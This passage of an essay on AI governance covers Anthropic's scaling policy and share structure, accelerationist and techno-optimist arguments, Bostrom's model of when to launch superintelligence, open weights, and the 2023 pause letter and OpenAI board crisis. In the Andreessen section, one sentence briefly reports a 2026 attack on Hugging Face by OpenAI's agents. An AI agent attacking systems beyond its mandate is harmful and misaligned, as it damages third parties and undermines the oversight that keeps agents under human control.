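Mowshowitz likes the recruiting mechanism but sees a flaw in it. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic have to fit its culture, so they may praise a practice because they expect Anthropic to approve, and rivals then overestimate how much recruits care about it. This error would usually do good by pushing rivals towards safety, but the effect would be fragile, because a rival that noticed the error could stop making the effort.

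### What rivals copied and what Anthropic gave up

The best test is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of if-then commitments that Anthropic published in September 2023. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. If a model became able, for example, to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to introduce the next level of protection against misuse and theft. The company defined levels 2 and 3 in detail and left level 4 and above largely undefined. The policy's force came from a passage, quoted by PC Gamer, that required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

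Anthropic (2026) writes that its rivals OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies built filters like its own to block bioweapons requests. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks. This is strong evidence for the doctrine, though it comes from the company whose strategy it supports. The rivals may have been imitating Anthropic, but they may also have been responding to the British government, which was asking the large developers for their safety policies that same autumn, before its AI safety summit. OpenAI also followed Anthropic in promising to admit embedded evaluators, but Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

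On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped the commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update so far. Anthropic gave several reasons:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies end, more powerful models are available.
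- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The research organisation RAND had judged the strictest standard for protecting a model from theft, aimed at stopping the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".
- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly, and the American debate had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

Firstpost adds that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. This is a problem for the doctrine that competition spreads good practice from the leader to its rivals, because here competition helped undo a practice at the company that had introduced it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic cannot. Rivals that follow Anthropic in tightening their rules may also follow it in loosening them.

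Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. It publishes nonbinding safety goals and grades itself on them, and every three to six months it reports on its models' risks, with outside review in some circumstances. It can fairly say that the old policy worked inside the company, because meeting level 3 led it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons requests, which it switched on in May 2025. If it had kept the pause clause, it might have had to pause alone over a test result that nobody could interpret.

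Many people had relied on the clause anyway. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on LessWrong, accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had tied itself "to the mast". A critic replied that Anthropic employees had used that image more than a dozen times to contrast the policy with any vaguer promise not to advance the state of AI, which the critic believed Anthropic had already broken.

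The older complaint is that Anthropic speeds up AI development. Mowshowitz argues that it draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practice and one towards superintelligence. He has a low opinion of its safeguards, so he thinks the harm outweighs the benefit, especially as Amodei grants that a company in second place can still lead others to improve. Anthropic's spending suggests that the race towards superintelligence is real. It has committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Neither side can show how much of the industry's speed is due to Anthropic, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The adoption of safety frameworks is easier to see than acceleration, which gives Anthropic the better anecdotes but does not make its benefit to safety any larger.

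### Who can hold the companies to their missions

Both companies tried to give a body with no financial stake authority over the people running the business. At OpenAI this was the nonprofit's board, which fired Altman in November 2023. He was back within days.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and they choose their own successors. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but it can replace the directors who could. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, was a managing director of GiveWell, and the other trustees are the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the head of a national-security think tank and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

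The trust's board majority has been weaker in practice. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the LessWrong contributor loops (2026) notes that one of the trust's four seats had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, with Dario Amodei entitled to break a tie. The trust agreement was still secret in October, so outsiders could not tell who could dissolve the trust or how.

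Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides its stock into five classes:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent in all | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
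| F | One share, held by a company of the seven founders | 50.1 percent on most matters, including directors the trust does not choose | No |
| T | One share, held by the trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and Lichtenberg (2026) calculates in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that they could give away 98 percent and keep their control. That control ends only when fewer than three of them have remained at the company for 90 days. If most of them cannot agree on a vote, their votes are divided in the same proportions as those of Class A holders.

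The arrangement protects the mission less well from the founders than from outside shareholders, who cannot outvote them. As Mowshowitz reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic will also use an exemption for controlled companies to put Daniela Amodei on its nominations and governance committee, where stock exchange rules normally require independent directors.

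Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes a message from that day in which Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to train and release models and not to bend to business or political pressure. Mowshowitz had read the filing to mean that Anthropic would admit evaluators without waiting for other companies, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Public shareholders can neither make the company go faster nor make it keep Amodei's promise, which depends on the founders, the employees and four trustees.

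## The accelerationist case, 2022 to 2023

Anthropic's founders gave it trustees and separate share classes because they believe a company building powerful AI needs to be restrained. In 2022 a few anonymous Twitter users began to argue that restraining AI was more dangerous than letting it develop freely, a position they called effective accelerationism. By the end of 2023 the prominent Silicon Valley investor Marc Andreessen had publicly adopted much of it.

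### From Warwick to Twitter

The word "accelerationism" already had a darker meaning. In the 1990s the philosopher Nick Land and Sadie Plant led a small circle at the University of Warwick in England called the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit. Land treated capitalism and computing as a single process that feeds itself, since profit pays for better machines, which bring more profit. He expected it to dissolve governments, traditions and eventually humanity, and he did not want anyone to stop it. Left-wing writers later borrowed the word for a plan to push technology forward until it outgrew capitalism.

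Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, kept Land's idea of capitalism as a form of intelligence but took a hopeful view of it. He wrote as "Beff Jezos", a play on the name of Amazon's founder. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates his announcement of the movement to May 2022 and reports that several people replied asking what "e/acc" was. In a March 2023 conversation transcribed as *Twitter Spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon recalled meeting another anonymous user, bayeslord, in Twitter's live audio rooms. He said they bonded over mocking effective altruists, AI safety and people who want to control how others live, whom he called the "hallmonitor complex". When Forbes published Verdon's real name in December 2023, his account had about 67,000 followers, according to Studio Dirt.

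### The argument from physics

The theory dates from 10 July 2022, when Beff Jezos and bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from the work of the physicist Jeremy England on "dissipative adaptation". England studied matter that an outside source of energy keeps driving, as sunlight drives the chemistry of a pond. He built on a result by Gavin Crooks, which compares the chance that matter follows a particular path with the chance that it later retraces that path exactly:

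P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(Q/kT)

Q is the heat that the change releases into its surroundings, T is the temperature of those surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. The more heat a change releases, the less likely it is to be reversed. Matter driven by an outside energy source therefore tends to settle into arrangements that absorbed and released a lot of energy as they formed, and some of these look as if they were designed for that source. A molecule that copies itself is an example, because making each copy releases heat and the copy seldom breaks down into its ingredients again.

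Verdon and bayeslord go from there to a political conclusion in five steps:

1. The universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy, or disorder.
2. Life replicates because more organisms do this faster, so evolution is a special case of the principle.
3. Intelligence speeds up adaptation by letting organisms find resources within a single lifetime.
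4. Companies and states are larger organisms that compete for resources. Capitalism moves resources to the more useful ones, and so it is a form of intelligence too.
5. Anyone who speeds up the growth of civilisation and intelligence is following the "will of the universe", and anyone who slows it is resisting.

The first step draws a conclusion that Crooks's equation does not support. The equation compares a change with its own reversal and does not rank different futures against each other. A forest fire gives off enormous heat and practically never runs backwards, but that does not mean forests must burn. Which structures form depends on the paths available to the matter involved. England's idea also concerns the energy that matter releases while a structure is forming, whereas the accelerationist version needs a law about how much energy the finished structure will consume. Nothing in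 the equation is specific to minds, and even a dark, lifeless rock turns nearly all the sunlight that reaches it into heat.

The fourth step borrows again, this time from the biologist Ronald Fisher, who showed that natural selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate set by the variation in fitness among its members. Verdon and bayeslord infer that regulators who narrow the range of what companies may try also slow society's adaptation. But fitness in Fisher's theorem means reproductive success, and the equivalent for a company is survival in the market, which may not benefit anyone else. Their case for variety is better without the biology. Nobody knows in advance which uses of a new technology will turn out well, so it helps to let many people try, as long as those who fail do not ruin everyone else.

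Even if the first four steps were true, the fifth would not follow, because the universe's tendency to do something is not a reason to help it. A reader commenting on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* illustrated this with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills her nutrients to pass to younger living things. According to a contributor to the EA Forum thread *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, accelerationists tend to reply that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. But an outcome can be inevitable without being good. And if growth were inevitable, the safety camp could not threaten it and it would not need a movement to defend it.

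Most supporters' views probably never depended on the physics. In *What is up with e/acc*, a sympathetic writer on LessWrong describes them as people who like new technology and see a ban on AI much as they would see a ban on penicillin. In this account, they consider a rogue AI so unlikely that they expect AI to save far more lives than it takes.

Others openly hope that AI will succeed humanity. Verdon and bayeslord say they have no particular allegiance to biological life, and they expect intelligence to move to other materials to reach the stars. They dismiss the fear that unconscious machines could replace conscious beings because, they say, evolution would put such machines at a disadvantage. They give no evidence for this, and their own first principle favors whatever captures energy, conscious or not. In another LessWrong discussion, *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a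 defender of Verdon calls it a smear to infer that he would accept a murderous AI. The defender thinks the two sides really disagree about whether markets will make AI serve people without anyone planning it.

### Andreessen's case

Marc Andreessen's argument also centred on trust in markets, but it left out the thermodynamics. He had co-founded the browser company Netscape before becoming a venture capitalist, and Guzman (2023) pointed out in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world* that AI was central to many of the start-ups his firm was backing.

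Andreessen (2023) begins *Why AI Will Save the World* by arguing that smarter people do better in school, work, health and most other parts of life, and that intelligence gave humanity its science, medicine and art. Because AI can add to everyone's intelligence, he argues, it can improve nearly everything people do. He imagines a patient AI tutor for every child, a collaborator for every scientist and an adviser for every political leader.

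Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated the essay, objects that people have also used intelligence to build weapons, and that a better adviser would help a commander who wants to kill as many people as possible. Bostrom makes the same point about machines in his orthogonality thesis. Andreessen's evidence about individuals also comes from societies whose laws and customs limit what clever people can do to others.

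On jobs, he appeals to standard economics. Machines lower the cost of a product, its price falls, buyers spend the savings on something else, and that spending creates work for the people the machines displaced. He applies this even to an AI that could do every existing job, because human wants have no limit. But such an AI might do the new jobs too, in which case the extra demand would employ more machines. Four months later he answered with the principle of comparative advantage, which says that even someone who is better at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. The principle is sound, but it guarantees only that people could still find something to trade, not that they could live on what they earned if copies of the machine were cheap enough.

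Andreessen compares the demand for AI regulation to Prohibition, when Baptists campaigned against alcohol out of conviction and bootleggers profited from the ban. He argues that the Baptists of AI sincerely fear extinction, that the bootleggers are chief executives who want a licensed cartel, and that the bootleggers win. He cites the American banking reforms of 2010, after which the "too big to fail" banks grew larger. He concedes that questioning people's motives does not refute their arguments. Jacobs notes that Andreessen never examines his own motives, though he stands to become much richer if AI succeeds.

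He answers the fear of extinction by saying that AI has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a rejoinder from another venture firm, Point Nine, objects that this claim contains a remarkable number of doubtful assumptions. The arguments of Good and Bostrom require only a system that plans well toward some outcome, which a chess program can do without being alive.

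Andreessen had a better point when he asked which experiment could prove the pessimists wrong and how anyone would know that danger was near. In June 2023 they had little to say in answer. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents counts against his assurance that people control AI as they control any other tool, though it is far from evidence that AI will cause human extinction.

In October, Andreessen (2023) published a broader and angrier text, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He argues that everything good depends on growth, and that an economy can grow only through more people, more natural resources or better technology. Since populations are starting to shrink and resources are limited, he concludes that lasting growth depends on technology. He names Beff Jezos, bayeslord and Nick Land among his "patron saints" and borrows Land's phrase "techno-capital machine". But he insists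 that the machine works for people and that humans will always be technology's masters. Land expected the opposite, and Verdon was content for intelligence to leave the human body behind. Andreessen also denies that his philosophy is political or utopian, which Meyer (2023) rejects in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

### Markets, mistakes and control

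The manifesto's case for markets comes largely from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people. Prices let people act on knowledge they don't have themselves, while a central planner never has enough of it. Competition also punishes companies that sell bad products, a check that government departments don't face when they make bad rules. Andreessen's main example is nuclear power. He blames the precautionary principle, the idea that a technology must be proven safe before people use it, for blocking a source of clean energy, and he calls the result perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime.

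This is a strong argument against a government agency that would choose which AI products people may have, but a weaker one against rules aimed at catastrophe. Markets correct a mistake when someone notices it, the people responsible suffer for it and there is another chance to do better. Extinction would leave no other chance. Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep about 2 percent of the value they create and the other 98 percent goes to society, and takes this as proof that innovation is philanthropic. But if most of the benefit goes to outsiders, most of the harm can fall on them too. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, however many people it hurts, so its owners have less reason than society to prevent a rare disaster.

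His deeper fear is of the people who would control AI. He expects AI to become the "control layer for everything", so a small group that decided what it may say would hold enormous power over what people can think and learn. He compares the advocates of alignment to the officials who pressed social media companies to remove posts, and predicts that any system of restriction will grow once it exists. He also argues that AI, unlike plutonium, is made of code and published mathematics, so only a world government watching every computer could stop it.

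The comparison with plutonium is fair for small models, which anyone with some training can build. Frontier models need specialised chips in quantities that only a few companies can afford, and a government can inspect those companies without monitoring personal computers. Andreessen could answer that the threshold for inspection will fall as the technology gets cheaper. His warning about who holds power also applies to private companies, and is a reason to worry that only a handful of them can build frontier models.

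### What a year of delay costs

Andreessen writes that any slowdown of AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Whether delay would kill more people than it saves depends partly on how much it reduces the risk of extinction. If a year's delay led to 30 million deaths, and extinction would kill all 8 billion people now alive, the delay would be expected to save more lives than it lost only if it cut the probability of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

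The 30 million is an assumption. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, so it supposes that advanced AI would prevent nearly half of all deaths. Other inputs give other answers:

| Assumption | Loss from delay | Loss from extinction | Break-even cut in risk, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 30 million lives | 8 billion lives | 0.4 |
| AI would prevent every death | 62 million lives | 8 billion lives | 0.8 |
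| AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | 6.2 million lives | 8 billion lives | 0.08 |
| The delay lasts five years | 150 million lives | 8 billion lives | 1.9 |
| Years of life count, with 10 lost per preventable death and 40 per person in an extinction | 300 million years | 320 billion years | 0.09 |
| 100 billion future people count too | 30 million lives | 108 billion lives | 0.03 |

The last row shows how quickly counting future generations changes the result. With the numbers in Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", the cut in risk needed to justify delay becomes negligible. Counting years of life instead of lives also favours delay, because most people who die are old. But if AI could give old people centuries of healthy life, everyone would have about as much to lose, and the comparison would again depend on the number of lives.

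Nobody knows how much a year's delay would reduce the risk from AI. If a year of extra safety work removed a tenth of it, a 10 percent risk would fall by one percentage point, well above the 0.4 points needed to offset the deaths caused by waiting. A 2 percent risk would fall by only 0.2 points, and the delay would kill more people than it saved. The deaths caused and prevented would be equal at a risk of 3.75 percent. Andreessen, who sees no risk, is consistent in thinking that delay only kills people. Musk, who puts the risk at 10 to 20 percent, could consistently agree only if he believed that safety research achieves very little.

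The size of L also depends on what slows down. A pause in training more powerful models would not stop doctors and chemists from using existing ones, so only deaths that a stronger model would have prevented count against the pause. But other catastrophes could end the world during the pause. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the dangers of waiting against the risk of launching. He was surprised at how easily accepting an AI risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity. He adds that selfish developers who want to survive would accept even worse odds, so sharing safety techniques with them may not always make the world safer.

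### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom had argued for patience for the sake of people who might one day live, while noting that speed matters more to people already alive. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) works out how much more, counting only existing people. It likens building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, because everyone now alive will otherwise die anyway.

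His simplest model has two options, to launch now or never. Without superintelligence, people have 40 more years on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine holds everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97 percent, but that limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

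A more realistic model allows for waiting while safety improves. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after a successful one, p₀ the risk of catastrophe today and r the speed at which safety work shrinks that risk. The best time to wait is then:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Under Bostrom's formula, a negative result means people should launch at once. If safety work removes 10 percent of the risk each year, he finds that an initial risk of 5 percent justifies no delay, 20 percent justifies about eight months and 50 percent justifies 9.4 years. If safety never improves, he finds that an immediate launch is best even at a risk of 95 percent, because waiting would not reduce the risk.

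These results strongly favour haste because of the death rate Bostrom assumes. He sets m₀ at 2.5 percent a year, which is one divided by 40. At that rate, 200 million of the 8 billion people alive would die in the first year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 0.8 percent a year, since most people will die decades from now. With that rate, his formula makes an immediate launch best only up to a risk of about 6 percent, down from about 19 percent, again assuming safety improves by 10 percent a year. For a risk of 20 percent, the best wait grows from eight months to about eleven years, or rather less once the ageing of today's population is included. The advice to launch soon still holds for people who think the risk is small or safety work very fast, but not for many whose estimates fall in between.

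Bostrom's other adjustments have smaller effects. Someone who cares less about the distant future should usually wait longer, and someone who expects life after superintelligence to be much better should wait less. He also tries a model in which each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before, since few people would bet their life on a coin toss to double its length. The recommended waits grow modestly in that model. The old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, and he thinks a society that gives priority to its worst-off members should move faster.

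His most useful result is that a pause of months or a few years improves safety more just after a system capable of superintelligence exists than it would earlier. He expects safety research to go fastest then, because researchers can test the system itself and use it to help them. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei also wants extra time to study real systems, but he wants capability gains to slow now. Whether they disagree depends largely on whether today's models are close enough to the dangerous ones to justify stopping to study them.

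Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do harm. Work could move to secret military programmes or to less careful countries, or chips could pile up so that progress explodes when the pause ends. Enforcement could also require a state with frightening powers. He most favours a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead, but he estimates that any such lead is currently only a few months.

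The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances, and in *Full speed ahead* he cites Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and a recent paper by Amodei as examples. In the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper, a critic objected that ordinary people care about more than the length of their own lives, and predicted that others would quote the paper as a general case for speed. Bostrom replied that he would not defend its perspective as the whole truth about ethics but thought it deserved a place in a broader view. His model leaves out most people's wish for their children and their culture to outlast them.

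### Defensive acceleration

In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, took a position between the camps in a 10,000-word essay, "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) presented as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin agreed that technology has done immense good and that delaying it does harm. But he thought the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that companies seeking profit will not find the right direction on their own.

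Buterin calls his position d/acc, short for decentralised, democratic and differentiated defensive acceleration (Buterin, 2025, *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*). He wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as vaccines and cleaner indoor air against pandemics, secure software against hackers, and tools that help readers judge what is true. When defence is easy, people can stay safe without handing power to a central protector. This answers Andreessen's fear of tyranny, because governments have fewer emergencies with which to justify control, and it gives the safety camp some of the protection it wants.

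In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) valued Buterin's essay for combining ideas that others treat as opposites, whereas many writers offer a single command such as "stop" or "go faster". When Buterin explained d/acc on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host introduced a programme that the start-up investor Entrepreneur First had built around the idea. It paid founders' living costs for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000 in their companies.

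The weakness of Buterin's case for defensive technology is that many technologies serve both attack and defence, and a general AI system is the clearest example. Software that finds security flaws helps whoever uses it first. His optimism also draws on problems such as smog and the hole in the ozone layer, which people solved after living with them for years. That approach fails if the first serious mistake with a superintelligence leaves no chance to correct it.

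According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin proposed making the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. He also described a "soft pause", in which controls built into hardware could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent. No other accelerationist proposal goes nearly as far, and the pause would need the kind of global coordination that d/acc hopes to avoid.

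### The argument for open weights

Decentralisation also depends on who holds the models. A model's weights are the billions or trillions of numbers it learns in training. *Free as in Speech, or Free as in Beer?* explains that people now usually call a model open-source if anyone may download and change its weights. Some researchers want a stricter definition of "open-source", so "open-weight" is the more exact term for these models.

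Andreessen argued in June 2023 that open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers, because students could learn from it, everyone could afford it and it would keep large companies under competitive pressure. Open weights also address the fear of a control layer, because no company or government can withdraw a model or change its answers once people have their own copies. Outside researchers can examine the model directly instead of relying on its maker's account. His firm, a16z, later argued in *Asserting American leadership in open source AI* that policymakers should protect open development from undue restraints and encourage its use. This policy would benefit the firm, because the start-ups it funds would otherwise have to rent models from their largest competitors.

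The main objection to open weights is that nobody can take a release back. A company can fix a model it runs on its own computers, or cut off a user who asks for help with a weapon. With open weights, users can remove the safeguards, and a flaw discovered later stays in every copy. Defenders of openness reply that hiding the weights would leave a few companies with an unsupervised advantage over everyone else, and that attackers may steal the weights anyway.

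The economic dispute has sharpened as open models have improved. After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, Dean Ball of OpenAI warned that the dominance of such models could lead to "full AI communism", with AI a public good instead of a market product. *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad* mocks him and accuses the frontier companies of wanting to be paid gatekeepers. Andreessen's essay had promised that competition would deliver both the fastest progress and free access for everyone. Ball worries that free access removes the profit that pays for the progress. A safety advocate might welcome the slower pace but not the uncontrolled copies.

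## The public split over AI risk in 2023

Before ChatGPT, people argued about AI risk mainly in philosophy papers, on forums such as LessWrong and inside a few companies. OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022, and AI Business' *OpenAI Fires CEO Sam Altman* reports that it had 100 million monthly users within three months. By May 2023 President Joe Biden was discussing regulation with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Researchers and executives who had shared their worries only with colleagues now had to decide whether to voice them publicly.

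### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause that included all the main developers, and a government moratorium if the companies could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, checked by independent auditors, to ensure that systems following them were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also asked for AI regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks on synthetic content, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

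Companies could have kept selling their existing systems during the proposed pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). The drafters also quoted OpenAI, which had written that "at some point" it might be important to get an independent review before training new systems, and to limit how fast the computing power behind them grew. The drafters agreed and said that point had arrived.

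Early signatories of the letter included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun. Fortune (2023) reported that the institute's founders included the Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn, and that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented. The letter eventually drew 31,810 signatures, but few came from the leading laboratories, whose work the proposed pause would have stopped. No leading laboratory paused and no government ordered a moratorium.

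In 2025 the institute went much further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. That statement has 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter.

### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit run by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, published a 22-word statement. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people had signed it, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared a Turing Award, also signed. Hinton had left Google that month to speak more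 freely about the dangers. The signatories listed in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also include OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its chief technology officer, Mira Murati. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that Meta's executives were missing from the list.

Hendrycks told Roose that he kept the statement short because people who agreed about the danger disagreed about its nature and the remedies, and that a list of 30 proposals would have diluted the message. He called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had admitted their concerns only in private. The short text was also easy to sign because it required nothing specific of the companies. Their three chief executives all signed it and continued developing AI, though they had not signed the pause letter, which would have required sacrifices from the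 companies.

Altman told the Senate that he supported regulation, including a government licence for makers of the most powerful models. He and two colleagues also suggested an international agency for AI, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) ran under a headline asking whether the warning was a marketing ploy. The suspicion is reasonable, because an executive who warns that his product might end humanity is also advertising how powerful it is, and a licensing system would burden new competitors more than OpenAI. But marketing does not explain why Hinton, who gave up a job, or Bengio, a professor, joined the warning. Altman and Musk were also writing to each other about who could be trusted with AI in 2015, when they had nothing to sell.

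### Technologists who rejected the premise

LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, and Andrew Ng, who had helped to found Google's deep-learning team, argued against the pause in a joint online conversation that April. LeCun thought it was too early to work on making human-level AI safe, because engineers need a design before they can work out its safety features and nobody knew how to build such a system. Ng objected that governments would be halting a technology they did not understand, which would hurt competition and set a bad precedent. In response to the extinction statement, he argued that AI would help people survive other threats to humanity, such as pandemics and climate change, so anyone who cared about human survival should want it sooner.

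Ng's reply has the same structure as the argument in Andreessen's October manifesto, and both omit a number they depend on, the probability that AI itself causes the catastrophe. LeCun's reply is about timing. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a related argument, that the dangers will not arrive suddenly and people will have time to change course.

Amodei signed the extinction statement but not the pause letter, and his later explanation is close to LeCun's. In his September 2026 call for pacing, Amodei argued that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. There is some historical support for this, since alignment researchers had nothing like a general AI system to experiment on before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and worked mostly on theory. Unlike LeCun, however, Amodei thought systems worth fearing were a few years away.

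Amodei's objection applies to only part of the letter. A regulator, an audit system and a register of large computing clusters all take years to set up, and work on them can begin before a dangerous model exists. *We're Not Ready*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued along these lines. It put the risk of transformative AI within a few years above 10 percent and said that security against theft alone could take years to build. It favored having the whole world pause at once but was less sure about a partial pause. A partial pause stops only the developers who are willing to comply, which is also why the institute had insisted on including everyone.

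### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit tried to use their authority over the company. Sutskever, one of the directors, had thought for at least a year that Altman should go. In a 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he had waited because most of the board was friendly with Altman until several directors left for unrelated reasons.

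That left three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University centre for security and technology. They asked Sutskever for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo as a disappearing email, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to shut down the discussions. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

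On Friday 17 November the four directors fired Altman. In a statement published by OpenAI (2023), they said the reason was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered its work, but they gave no example. Murati became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Greg Brockman as chairman but expected him to keep his job. He resigned the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) lists three more departures, including that of the director of research. McCauley later testified that she had heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

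According to Sutskever, over the weekend the directors considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. He thought the talks took place on the Saturday and did not know which side had started them. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call and sounded excited, but they raised practical obstacles and the talks soon ended. Sutskever opposed the merger and remembered Toner as its strongest supporter.

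He also recalled a meeting at which executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, which would be contrary to its mission. Toner replied that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. The charter's promise to stop competing with a careful rival helps explain her answer. Sutskever accepted that she could be right in extreme circumstances, but did not think the circumstances then were extreme enough.

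On Sunday 19 November the board replaced Murati, who had been pressing for Altman's return, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shear's term lasted two days, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. On Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI department, so any employees who left had an obvious place to go. Nearly the whole staff, 770 people according to The Free Press, signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman came back. Sutskever signed it too. He testified in 2026 that he had wanted to save the company from destruction, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). He had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way.

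On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat, and the new directors promised an independent review of what had happened.

### Whether ideology explains the firing

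The Free Press described the affair as a fight between effective altruists and accelerationists over "the soul of Silicon Valley". It called two of the directors supporters of effective altruism. It also noted that Altman did not call himself an accelerationist but had tweeted in 2022 "you cannot outaccelerate me". An unnamed source told the paper that almost all the employees who threatened to quit were accelerationists.

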